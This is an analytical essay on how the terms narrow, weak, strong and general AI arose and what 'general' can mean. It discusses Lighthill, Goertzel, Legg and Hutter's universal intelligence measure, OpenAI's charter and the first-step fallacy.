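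### Lighthill's three categories

The Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill took a bleaker view of generality. Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked him as an outsider to survey the field, and it published the result in 1973. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the work into three categories:

- A, "advanced automation", aimed to replace people with machines for specific purposes, such as reading handwriting or translating.
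- C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system, used computer models to test theories in neurobiology and psychology.
- B, a "bridge" between the other two, consisted of building robots. By this he meant devices or programs that mimicked some human functions, such as common-sense problem solving, without doing a useful job.

Workers in category A had hoped for techniques that would apply widely, but Lighthill reported that experience had increasingly forced them to conclude that a program succeeded only if its designers built in detailed knowledge of the problem. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from mass-spectrometer data. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion" for the failure of general techniques, meaning that the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows extremely rapidly as more pieces are added. A general-purpose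 program, the long-term goal of category B, seemed to him as remote as ever.

Lighthill's Category A is close to what people now call narrow AI, and his Category C is close to weak AI in Searle's sense. He considered their aims perfectly distinct. He was right, because a program can read postcodes without resembling a brain, and a model of the visual cortex can be good without being able to read anything. Later writers who used "weak AI" as a synonym for narrow AI gave both kinds of work the same name.

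Lighthill also discounted the limited success of chess programs. The best played like county club players, and he attributed this mainly to the people who had written the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. He thought the intelligence was human and the computer contributed "speed, reliability and biddability". This reasoning would not apply to a program that learned for itself how to score positions. Lighthill noted that nobody at the time considered learning programs suitable for chess.

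In *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, McCarthy answered that the three categories left out AI's own subject, the study of problem solving independently of both applications and brains. On this view, a researcher programs chess to find out how search works. He also thought Lighthill was wrong about chess programs, since experiments had shown that choosing which lines of play to examine mattered more than scoring positions.

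Lighthill pointed to an automatic landing system, built with conventional engineering, that performed better than human pilots. McCarthy replied that it relied on radio signals and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. To land on an unprepared dirt strip, a system would have to find the strip by sight, tell it from a road, and cope with potholes and perhaps cows. Both tasks are "landing an aircraft", so we cannot tell from a task's name how narrow it is.

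### Kurzweil's label and Goertzel's use of it

In a September 2002 article, Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who had argued with Searle in 1999, answered the charge that AI had failed by pointing to systems that already worked, each in its own area. He called these systems "narrow AI", using the term to give AI credit for what it had done, and he called strong AI the culmination of the same trend.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who did much to spread the term AGI, used "narrow AI" to point out that mainstream AI was not attempting what he wanted to build, a machine that could enter an unfamiliar situation and work out how to achieve its goals there. Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up the term from one of Kurzweil's books. He applied it to Deep Blue and to the driverless car from Stanford that had won a race run by DARPA, the American military research agency. Both excited him, but he said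 that "they just do one particular thing". He also doubted Kurzweil's view that narrow systems were steps towards general ones.

Several accounts date the phrase "narrow AI" too late. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, write that Kurzweil introduced it in 2005 to distinguish narrow AI from AGI. His book *The Singularity Is Near* came out that year, but he had used the phrase in an article three years earlier, and he contrasted it with strong AI, not AGI. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers Kurzweil using "strong" and "narrow" as opposites around 2002, when Goertzel and a co-editor were looking for a title for their book on AGI. Since both words in the phrase are ordinary English, someone may well have combined them before Kurzweil did.

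### How two pairs of labels became one

Goertzel objected to calling the machines he wanted to build "strong AI" because the term already had a meaning in philosophy and because the opposite of strong is weak. He thought it "needlessly insulting" to call existing systems weak, particularly as Deep Blue was a strong chess player. Kurzweil had avoided this by pairing "strong" with "narrow", but Goertzel found the pairing unsatisfactory.

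Goertzel described that meaning loosely, as Searle's hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. Searle's thesis is about programs, not behaviour. Someone could accept the thesis and still deny a mind to a machine that produced perfect conversation by looking up stored replies, because that would be the wrong program. Someone else could credit a machine with a mind because of how it behaves, without believing that its program gave it one.

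Goertzel's concern about confusion was reasonable, because the meaning of "strong AI" had already shifted. Searle used the phrase for the thesis that the right program would give a machine a mind. People easily extended it to machines, calling one "a strong AI" if its program gave it a mind. They then assumed that such a machine could do whatever human beings can do, and eventually used the phrase for any machine with that range of abilities, whether or not it had a mind.

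Kurzweil had less reason than most to notice the change, because he believed that conversation would soon reveal whether a machine lacked understanding. If he was right, any machine that can do everything people do also understands, and one term can cover both the ability and the understanding.

Once "strong" meant general, "weak" came to mean narrow simply because it was the opposite of strong. Rehak (2025) uses the labels this way in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, a critique of popular claims about AI that divides AI systems into two types. Domain-specific systems, which he calls artificial narrow intelligence or weak AI, are useful only in the task area their makers designed them for. Universal systems, which he calls AGI or strong AI, would be able to learn autonomously and think abstractly, and would have creativity, motivation, consciousness and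 emotions.

Some of these are abilities and others are states of mind, so the two types do not cover every case. A machine that could do any job a person can do but felt nothing would not be domain-specific, but it would not be AGI in Rehak's sense either, because it would lack consciousness and emotions. People who use the merged labels would probably call it narrow, because that is the only lesser label available.

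### Four things narrowness could measure

People call a system narrow on at least four grounds: the goal its makers trained or designed it to pursue, the range of tasks it can do, how much learning one task helps it with another, and how much work people must do to adapt it to each new use. These grounds hardly differ for Deep Blue. Its designers built it to win at chess, it did nothing else, and its knowledge of chess was no help with any other problem. IBM's engineers could adjust it between games of the 1997 match. The Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines* describes its purpose more specifically, as "designed to do one thing: defeat Garry Kasparov".

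The four do not coincide in the line of game-playing programs that began with AlphaGo. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo first on records of games between strong human players and then on games against itself. In 2017 the company presented AlphaZero, which used no human games. Given the rules of chess, Go or shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, it learned by playing against itself until it could beat a leading program at each. MuZero followed in 2019 and learned the same three games and 57 Atari video games without having the rules built into its search. Instead, it learned to predict the consequences of its moves that mattered for choosing the next one.

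DeepMind trained a separate neural network for each game, although its programs seem to broaden from one game (AlphaGo) to three (AlphaZero) and then sixty (MuZero). The AlphaZero network that plays chess cannot play Go, so it is as narrow as AlphaGo. The learning method is much broader, because the same procedure worked for all three games. "AlphaZero" can mean either the method or a trained network, so people who disagree about whether it is narrow may be talking about different things. Newell noticed the same distinction in expert systems, which were specialised programs built around a general method.

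If narrowness means a lack of transfer, this line of programs made almost no progress. AlphaZero started shogi from scratch, with no help from what it had learned in chess, and MuZero did the same for each Atari game. This is the strongest reason for calling these programs narrow. Anyone who wanted a program for a fourth board game would have to train a new network and would gain nothing from the three existing ones.

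Each program in the line was, on the other hand, less narrow than the one before when judged by the work people must do for each new use. AlphaGo needed human games, whereas AlphaZero needed only the rules. MuZero needed less again, although people still connected it to each game, supplied the score and, in board games, told it which moves were legal in the current position. Lighthill's reason for discounting chess programs also no longer applied. No person wrote AlphaZero's evaluation of a position, so he could not have credited its judgement to the skill of its programmers.

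In 2007 Goertzel said that an AGI, unlike Deep Blue, should be able to learn a game by example and figure out the rules on its own. MuZero came close to doing this in 2019. This does not show that MuZero was an AGI, since Goertzel also expected an AGI to be able to go to a new country and learn its language and customs. But his contrast with Deep Blue no longer separated general systems from specialised ones.

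Jiang and colleagues draw a similar contrast. In their table, AGI learns for itself by interacting with its environment, while narrow AI has a fixed programming framework. AlphaZero fits neither column, because it learned by interaction but each trained network solves only one problem. A definition that lists several features can classify Deep Blue, which had none of the general ones, but not a system that has only some of them.

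### Language models and the goal of their training

Language models are hard to classify for the opposite reason. They can do many tasks, but their developers first train them only to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. If narrowness depends on the training goal, they are about as narrow as a system can be.

Rehak relies on this point when he writes that nobody should be impressed that ChatGPT can even imitate poems or academic articles. He argues that language models are optimised for this kind of imitation and that "nothing else is possible with this technology". He places them "undoubtedly" in the domain-specific category, along with Go computers and translation software.

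The goal a system is trained on is a poor guide to what it will be able to do. A model trained to predict the next word must learn different regularities for recipes, programs and proofs, and someone who knew only the goal could not have said which of these it would learn well. Natural selection also had a single criterion, favouring humans who left more descendants, yet people can do algebra. Developers now also train models on human ratings of their answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check, so next-word prediction no longer adequately describes the goal.

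Rehak also argues that language models are far from "general purpose" in their usefulness. He accepts that people can apply them in all kinds of contexts, because a model gives some response to any prompt. But he says that many responses are platitudes or fabrications, and that it takes a lot of knowledge of the context to tell whether a response is any good. He allows that the models are useful for entertainment, art, help with programming and mass-producing spam.

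This objection is partly fair, because counting every topic on which a system will produce text would greatly overstate its breadth. But poor answers show a low level of performance, and Rehak does not say how well a system must perform a task for that task to count toward its breadth. His list of uses covers more than one task area, which fits badly with his definition of a narrow system as useful only in the area its makers designed it for. Some of his examples are also out of date. He observes that an image generator cannot perform a regression analysis, but people now use a single chatbot to generate images and run regressions.

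He could reply that all these uses belong to one domain, the production of text. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, rejects that defence even though he agrees that language models are mostly narrow. A modern model translates, summarises, answers questions and writes code. Kriuk argues that calling this narrow because it "only does language" stretches the idea of a single domain "to the point of vacuity". By the same reasoning, a university would be narrow because its members mostly read and write.

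### Who does the adapting

Kriuk instead defines narrowness by who adapts the system. A system is narrow in a given setting if a person has to change its behavior from outside whenever the setting changes in a way that requires it. An image classifier that engineers must retrain for each new kind of picture is narrow by this definition, and so is a language model that someone must prompt, fine-tune (train further on examples of a particular task) or connect to a new collection of documents. Kriuk concludes that the prompt engineering industry is evidence of narrowness.

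He calls the effect of making models larger "triumphant" on coverage, the variety of tasks a system can handle. But he thinks scale has brought only partial progress in adapting without human help, and almost none in what he calls structural adaptation, the ability of a system to change its own form to suit a problem. For example, a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, remains a transformer even when a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, would solve the problem better.

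Kriuk treats narrowness as a matter of degree, and proposes an index of its opposite, adaptivity:

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings that people must choose to use the system on a new task, h_max is the number they would choose for a specialist system tuned by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. Suppose a specialist system needs 50 settings, and a more adaptable one needs 5 and performs 95 percent as well. The adaptable system's index is (1 − 5/50) × 0.95, or 0.855. A system that needed no settings and matched the specialist would score 1. Kriuk admits that the index is crude, but it has the advantage of defining in advance what would count as becoming less narrow.

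It is hard to decide what counts as a setting, or as a human acting from outside. Kriuk counts the choice of a prompt template as a setting, yet his fuller definition of adaptive intelligence accepts "in-context learning" as a way for a system to reconfigure itself. A model learns in context when it reads a few worked examples in a prompt and then solves a new case the same way, without any change to its stored parameters. So when a user supplies three examples and the model solves a fourth, the same event is evidence of narrowness under one of his definitions and of adaptivity under the other.

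Kriuk might say that it is some of each, since the user chose the examples and the model worked out the pattern. That is a sensible answer, but it means prompting alone cannot show that a model is narrow. One would also need to know how much the prompt left for the model to work out. A prompt that spells out every step leaves very little, while "Find out why this program crashes" leaves nearly everything. A model that responds to the second prompt by running the program, reading the error message and changing its approach is adapting without further human help.

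### The same definitions applied to a tax lawyer

Human specialists are a useful test of these definitions. An excellent tax lawyer could not safely perform surgery, yet few people would doubt that she has general intelligence.

If a narrow system is one that is useful only in the area it was trained for, a lawyer is not narrow, because outside her profession she can also cook, drive, comfort a friend and follow the plot of a film. We count these abilities as evidence that she is general, although she is an expert at none of them. If we require a language model to be an expert in every field before we call it general, the same standard makes the lawyer and everyone else narrow.

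Under Kriuk's definition, whether the tax adviser is narrow depends on how she learns of a change. If the government abolishes a tax allowance and she reads about it and changes her advice, she has adapted from within. If a senior partner sends her a memo telling her to stop claiming the allowance, someone has acted on her from outside, much as a user acts on a language model by writing a prompt. Most employees adapt in this second way several times a week. To avoid calling them narrow, Kriuk would need to distinguish telling from altering. Someone who writes a memo or a prompt says what they want and leaves the reader to act on it, whereas engineers who retrain a model alter it directly. With this distinction, the image classifier would still be narrow under his definition, but a language model would no longer be narrow merely because people give it instructions.

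The lawyer also doesn't obviously pass Kriuk's test of structural adaptation. When a problem suits a decision tree, she draws one on paper, but her brain doesn't take that form. A language model can do much the same by writing and running a program that builds the tree. Kriuk also counts the many people who train, tune and maintain a model as a hidden sign of its dependence, but the lawyer needed teachers for some twenty years and still attends courses.

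Transfer separates the two more clearly. If she moves to a country with a different tax code, she will not have to start from nothing, as AlphaZero did with shogi, because she already knows how statutes work and what clients tend to hide. She may be competent within a year. A language model given the foreign code can also apply much of what it learned elsewhere. But it is harder to tell how much of this is transfer, because its training text may already have included that code and thousands of pages of commentary on it. A fair comparison would need a tax code written after the model's training ended.

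The lawyer will also remember the new code next year, without having forgotten the old one. A language model that reads the code in a prompt doesn't retain it in its parameters, so someone has to store the code and supply it again in later conversations. Engineers can train the model on the code instead, but Kriuk lists learning new things without losing old ones among the problems that researchers have only partly solved. A critic who calls language models narrow can therefore name an ability that ordinary specialists have and test whether a model has it too. The critic could have a model taught one job after another for a year, without retraining on the earlier ones, and then check how many it can still do.

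## Artificial general intelligence and the meanings of "general"

A model that learned one task after another without forgetting any would be general in one sense. People who speak of artificial general intelligence often mean something else, and the researchers who first used the term did not agree on its meaning either.

### From "Real AI" to AGI

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared an arms race between countries whose factories could copy themselves, and he thought advanced AI could cause one even if nanotechnology failed. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable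 in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle.

Gubrud added that such systems did not have to be conscious or have any other ability their work did not require. He wanted to know whether a state could build and run its arsenal without people, who get tired, make mistakes and sometimes resist being sent to war. So he measured generality by how much human work a machine could take over.

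The term spread from a different source. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but soon decided it was better than the alternatives. He heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later.

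Documents from 2002 support this story but suggest that Legg's phrase was the book's subtitle before it became the title. Yudkowsky (2002) described his chapter as due to appear in *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, and Peter Voss gave the same book title for his chapter, *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002). Goertzel gives the publication date as 2005, but Springer published the hardback on 30 November 2006 and the electronic edition in January 2007.

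### What the name was for

The title "Real AI" would have been an open claim that other people's AI was not real. "AGI" was more polite, but its users had much the same complaint. Pei Wang, who helped organise the new field, explains in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) that many of its researchers regard AGI as simply the original AI. They added the G to distinguish it from work on specific problems, which had taken over the old name.

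According to Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* to a 2012 collection, the founders of AI wanted to build thinking machines, but ambitious projects such as the General Problem Solver and Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme fell short. Most researchers became wary and turned to problems in single domains. By the time of the AGI book, Pennachin and Goertzel complained in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* that colleagues treated general intelligence like a perpetual motion machine, although no known physical law forbids general intelligence. The name "AGI" gave a scattered minority of researchers something to organise around. They held a workshop in 2006, began regular conferences in 2008 and founded a journal in 2009.

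The publicity for the book quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying "We have collections of dumb specialists in small domains". He was complaining about the whole field, including the part he had helped to build. The publicity credited the remark to an interview in *HAL's Legacy*, a collection edited by David Stork, and dated it to 2000. But the collection had come out by 1997, so Minsky said this years before Legg suggested the name.

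The name also implied that existing successes belonged to a different project. Pennachin and Goertzel agreed that some narrow programs were extremely successful, and listed chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem-proving among the specialised areas. But they thought that solving such problems separately contributed less to "real AI" than most researchers believed. Wang and Goertzel went further in 2012 and discounted decades of work, writing that the growing number of results in narrow domains had brought no clear progress toward the field's original goals.

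Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, resented the term "artificial general intelligence". *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, an article in Scientific American, quotes her calling it "a pejorative". She said it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on limited aims, although some of those aims, such as playing games, later helped to advance the field. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a kinder account, in which people frustrated by projects like Deep Blue wanted to get back to the original goal.

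Wang's list of representative AGI projects sorts research by its purpose. He leaves out IBM's Watson and DeepMind's AlphaGo because they are not clearly oriented toward AGI. That is a reasonable way to list the members of a research community, but it doesn't measure how general a machine is. An AGI project might produce nothing that works, and a very general system might come by accident from a team that set out only to improve translation.

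Goertzel liked the name partly because it recalled the "g factor" of psychology, but the association can mislead. Psychologists introduced g to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. It describes differences between people, whereas AGI researchers wanted to know how many kinds of problem a single system could handle. Someone with a low g score can still shop, cook, gossip and find the way home, and no single program in 2002 could do all of these things.

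### A difference in kind

Goertzel later used the term "core AGI hypothesis" for the belief that justified a separate field. Under this hypothesis, systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise differ in kind from narrow systems, so building one is a different task from building the other. Wang and Goertzel wrote that most AGI researchers believe bundling special-purpose systems together cannot produce a general one.

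Pennachin and Goertzel argued that the best way to build one part of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside a complete system. For example, a program that only matches faces to names can ignore everything else about a face, but a mind also needs to notice that a person looks worried and remember that they have borrowed money.

The hypothesis allows a general intelligence to have specialised parts. Yudkowsky's chapter for the book described general intelligence as a system of internally specialised processes that depend on one another. A bundle of separate programs lacks that dependence. The dispute is therefore about whether engineers can build specialised programs separately and join them afterwards, or must design them as parts of a whole from the start.

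This claim would be weaker if someone connected a chess program, a translator, a planner and a few hundred other specialists, and the result handled unfamiliar problems as well as any system designed as a whole. It would also be weaker if a method developed for a narrow purpose produced broad systems with little change to the method. Something like this second case has happened. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 mainly to improve machine translation, and the same kind of network now underlies models that write programs, prove theorems and give legal advice.

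A defender can reply that these models are not bundles of specialists, and that their developers made them broad by training them on text about nearly everything, which building a translation system would not have required. This reply is enough to defend the claim about bundling. It is a weaker defense of the belief that general systems need a separate research tradition, because the developers came from the mainstream that AGI researchers had accused of abandoning the goal.

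The hypothesis is hard to test further without a way to measure partial progress. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, thought human-level AGI might be relatively easy to recognise, for instance in a robot that could graduate from a school or university, but found measures of partial progress much more controversial. Without an agreed measure, nobody can show that narrow work has failed to bring human-level AGI closer.

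### All computable environments

Legg, who had suggested the name, also helped to produce the most exact account of what "general" might mean. He and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve its goals in many different environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then turned this definition into a formula:

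Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The terms have the following meanings.

- π is the agent. It can be a program, an animal or a person, and all that matters is how likely it is to take each action after everything it has seen and done so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect reward.
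- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- E is the set of all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate. It is infinite.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.

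Υ(π), the sum of all these weighted rewards, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

Suppose, for example, that there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits, and so weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others scores about 0.001. A mediocre learner that earns half the reward in each of the two simple environments and nothing in the complex one scores about 0.19, which makes it nearly 200 times as intelligent as the specialist by this measure.

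Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence because it earns a very high reward in one fairly complex environment, chess, and almost none elsewhere. They rate it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after each observation, usually repeats the best one, and acts at random a tenth of the time. Such a program would lose to Deep Blue at chess every time, but it can learn simple regularities in a great many environments. They remark that Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

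Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they wanted to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. People who see the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers, but then gives 58. The data don't rule out 58, but intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and an agent that usually expected answers like 58 would do badly in most of the simple environments that dominate the sum.

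The measure scores agents higher or lower and has no pass mark. The highest-scoring agent is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with experience, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it. An average person would certainly score something, but Legg and Hutter did not know how much. They thought people would do well in very simple environments, but noted that much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. They wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

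Nobody can compute the answer, because no program can calculate K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the measure is a theoretical definition that cannot be applied directly to real agents. Researchers can estimate it by testing an agent on a sample of environments, or they can replace E with a smaller set, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests. Choosing the sample or set requires some of the judgement that the formula was meant to remove.

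The scores also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. In a language with a single short command for chess, the chess environment, where Deep Blue excels, would count for much more. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the language can change the ranking of agents, though they expect the effect to be small for capable agents and reasonably simple languages.

Even so, the formula has an advantage over most later definitions because it does not change when machines succeed. Legg and Hutter point out that tasks involving memory and arithmetic once seemed hallmarks of intelligence and became trivial for machines. They wanted a definition that would not have to change with technology. The drawback is that a claim to have reached some level of universal intelligence is almost as hard to check as to revise. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still treats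 their proposal as one of the main definitions of intelligence.

### The range of human tasks

Most people who use the term mean a system with abilities like a human's. Demis Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). Wang calls this kind of definition intuitive and widely accepted, but notes that critics find it too human-centred. Under this definition, a machine that solved problems beyond any person would not count as AGI if it could not follow a children's story.

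Whether an average person would meet Hassabis's definition depends on which people set the standard. No individual comes close to matching humanity as a whole, but if the standard is one ordinary adult, the average person meets it automatically. A machine would then qualify when testers could no longer find a cognitive task that such an adult can do and it cannot. That is still demanding, since one remaining exception might be enough to withhold the label, and the phrase "pretty much" does not specify how many exceptions to allow.

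The word "cognitive" narrowed the definition, since earlier descriptions of general machine intelligence included physical tasks. In 1970 Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, later proposed that a general machine should be able to enter a stranger's house and make coffee. According to Mitchell, common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

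This change is the opposite of the AI effect. People removed abilities from the definition because machines lacked them, not because machines had acquired them. As a result, a machine that met Hassabis's definition might still be unable to make coffee. Anyone who accuses sceptics of raising the bar for AGI should therefore also count the times enthusiasts lowered it.

### Most economically valuable work

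OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at ...". Gubrud had also defined AGI by the work it could take over, but he required only that a machine be usable in place of a person, while OpenAI requires it to outperform people. OpenAI's definition also counts only work that someone will pay for, which includes bookkeeping but not playing with one's own children.

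To satisfy the charter, a developer would have to list the kinds of work in an economy, decide how much each is worth, and show that its systems outperform people at work that makes up more than half of the total value, while operating largely on their own. Read literally, the charter also counts physical work. An average person would fall far short of this standard. She may be good at one or two occupations, but neither she nor anyone else outperforms the people who work in most of the others.

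OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "systems", in the plural, so a large set of specialists, each better than people at a single trade, could arguably meet the definition together. They would do so though they fit Minsky's description of a collection of dumb specialists. The core AGI hypothesis would not apply to them, because it concerns what a single system needs to be broad.

The test also changes with the economy. When most people worked on farms, a machine that did all farm work better than they could might have come close to passing. If machines do a kind of work so cheaply that nobody will pay much for it any more, that work may stop counting as economically valuable. The machines' achievement would then be discounted, as in the AI effect, without anyone changing their mind about intelligence. OpenAI could prevent this by fixing a list of occupations and wages from a particular year. Its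 chief executive, Sam Altman, has instead loosened the idea. He said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that people would probably not agree on the year it arrived.

### Learning new skills

Under all these human-centred definitions, a system could in principle qualify with abilities it already has. Voss instead wrote in *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002) that a system is general because it can gain new knowledge and skills and improve them, however few it starts with. Wang and Goertzel likewise wrote in 2007 that an AGI need not be able to solve every problem, only have the potential to solve any problem "given proper experience". In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, after allowing for its prior knowledge and amount of practice.

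Testers would apply this kind of definition by giving a system tasks that neither it nor its makers had met and recording how much experience it needs to do them well. Unlike the economic test, this one does not require a list of everything worth doing. An average person would pass easily on familiar kinds of task, since most adults can learn a new card game in ten minutes and learn to drive in a few dozen hours. They would do much worse at learning to navigate by echoes or memorising a telephone directory.

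A company and a critic could agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is general, because some definitions of AGI depend on what a machine can already do and others on what it can learn. A machine that did every existing job perfectly but could never learn another would be an AGI under OpenAI's charter until the jobs changed. Voss's definition covers a machine that starts out knowing nothing but can learn any job in a week, even before it can do any of them.

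Legg and Hutter's measure reflects both ability and adaptability, though Goldfeder and colleagues say that it emphasises ability more. An agent in Legg and Hutter's framework does not know which environment it is in, so it has to find out in order to collect reward consistently. Every reward counts from the first step, so an agent that learns slowly scores lower.

### Whether people are general

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, object that definitions based on people cannot define generality, because human intelligence is itself specialised. Evolution fitted us for skills that mattered to survival, such as seeing, moving and planning. They argue that we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen. Many people consider him the best chess player in history, yet writing a program that plays much better than he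 does is not particularly hard. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

The Carlsen example is about how well people play chess, not how many kinds of task they can do. Carlsen can play chess, and so can millions of weaker players. Setting the target at the best computer's performance can make anyone look narrow. Echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues also mention, is a better example of a limit on human breadth, because bats rely on it and hardly any humans can do it well.

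Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. They argued that brains are general in the way a Turing machine (an idealised computer that can carry out any computation) is, because a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that this is far from obvious, and even if it is true, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

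Neither standard is much use for sorting real systems. With unlimited time and memory, a cheap home computer can also carry out any computation, and so can Searle in his locked room with enough paper. Learning is harder than following rules, but no one has a brain with unlimited time and data. By the stricter standard, everything finite is narrow, so the label can't distinguish one machine or person from another.

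A more useful reply is that generality comes in degrees. Pennachin and Goertzel had already written, in the book that made the term known, that "human intelligence is not all that general". They noted that people are poor at estimating probabilities in the abstract but much better when the same problem arises in a familiar social situation. Outside the areas for which evolution equipped us, we have to rely on slow methods such as mathematics and computer programming. In 2011 Goertzel conceded that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, but added that some are more general than others. We can say that Kasparov is more general than Deep Blue, just as we can call some cities large without supposing that any city is infinitely large.

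The psychologist Alison Gopnik raises a difficulty for this reply. She told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", and that different abilities can conflict. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. A system that can do everything another can, and more, is plainly more general. But neither a child nor an adult can do everything the other can, so ranking them requires deciding how much learning and planning should count. Legg and Hutter's formula weights environments by their simplicity, while OpenAI's definition uses economic value.

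Goldfeder and colleagues would rather drop the word "general". They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They don't define "useful". An average person would not satisfy their definition, since nobody can learn to exceed everyone else at everything. They would measure this intelligence by how quickly it learns. They admit that the proposal resembles Chollet's, apart from his use of "general" and his comparison with human intelligence, so part of their dispute with AGI researchers is about a name.

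They do make the substantive claim that, because resources are limited, an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is very unlikely to fold proteins better than a specialist. This forecast could fail. But they allow an exception for a broad system that specialises internally, for example by sending each problem to a different part of its network. Unless they say in advance what internal specialisation would look like, they could explain away any broad system that matched the specialists by calling it a set of specialists.

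Goertzel faces a similar demand. The core AGI hypothesis claims that broad systems differ in kind from narrow ones, and to test it, its supporters would have to say how broad a system can become before the methods of narrow AI stop working. The hypothesis can be true even if generality comes in degrees. Height also comes in degrees, yet a builder can say roughly how tall a brick building can get before adding more bricks stops working.

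## Does a narrow success count as progress toward general intelligence?

If broad systems differ in kind from narrow ones, as Goertzel's core AGI hypothesis claims, critics have a reason to discount whatever a narrow system achieves. But many people who have never heard of the hypothesis also discount such achievements. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that does only task T has solved T.
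2. Such systems bring general intelligence no nearer.
3. Therefore the solution of T is no evidence of progress toward general intelligence.

The conclusion does not quite follow. The second premise is about what narrow systems lead to, while the conclusion is about what we can learn from them. A cough does not cause pneumonia, but a doctor still counts it as evidence of pneumonia. Similarly, a program might contribute nothing to a later general system and still show that its builders have found a powerful method. To make the argument valid, a critic has to add that narrow successes are no more likely when the field is approaching general intelligence than when it is not.

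The first premise was true of Deep Blue. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), until very recently every AI system in practical use was so clearly narrow that no serious researcher claimed otherwise. The premise is harder to apply to AlphaZero, because its learning method is much broader than any of its trained networks. It is also harder to apply to language models because, as Kriuk reasonably argued, "language" is too broad to count as one domain. Most of the dispute is about the second premise.

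### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the name "first-step fallacy" for the belief that an early success in AI shows that the rest will follow. One of his examples, from his work on machine translation, was the sentence "The box was in the pen". If the box is a toy box, people know that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A program that has information only about words cannot work this out, however well it translates easier sentences.

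The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) that calling an achievement a first step assumes that there is a successful last one. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the claims of AI researchers to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

The monkey was not making progress, because nobody can reach the moon by climbing better. But in 1926 Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose about 41 feet, lower than many monkeys climb. That was progress towards the moon, since engineers later got there by building better rockets. An observer could not have told from the height alone which of the two was a first step, and would have had to know whether anyone could extend the method. Anyone who compares AI to the monkey is assuming that nobody can extend AI's methods.

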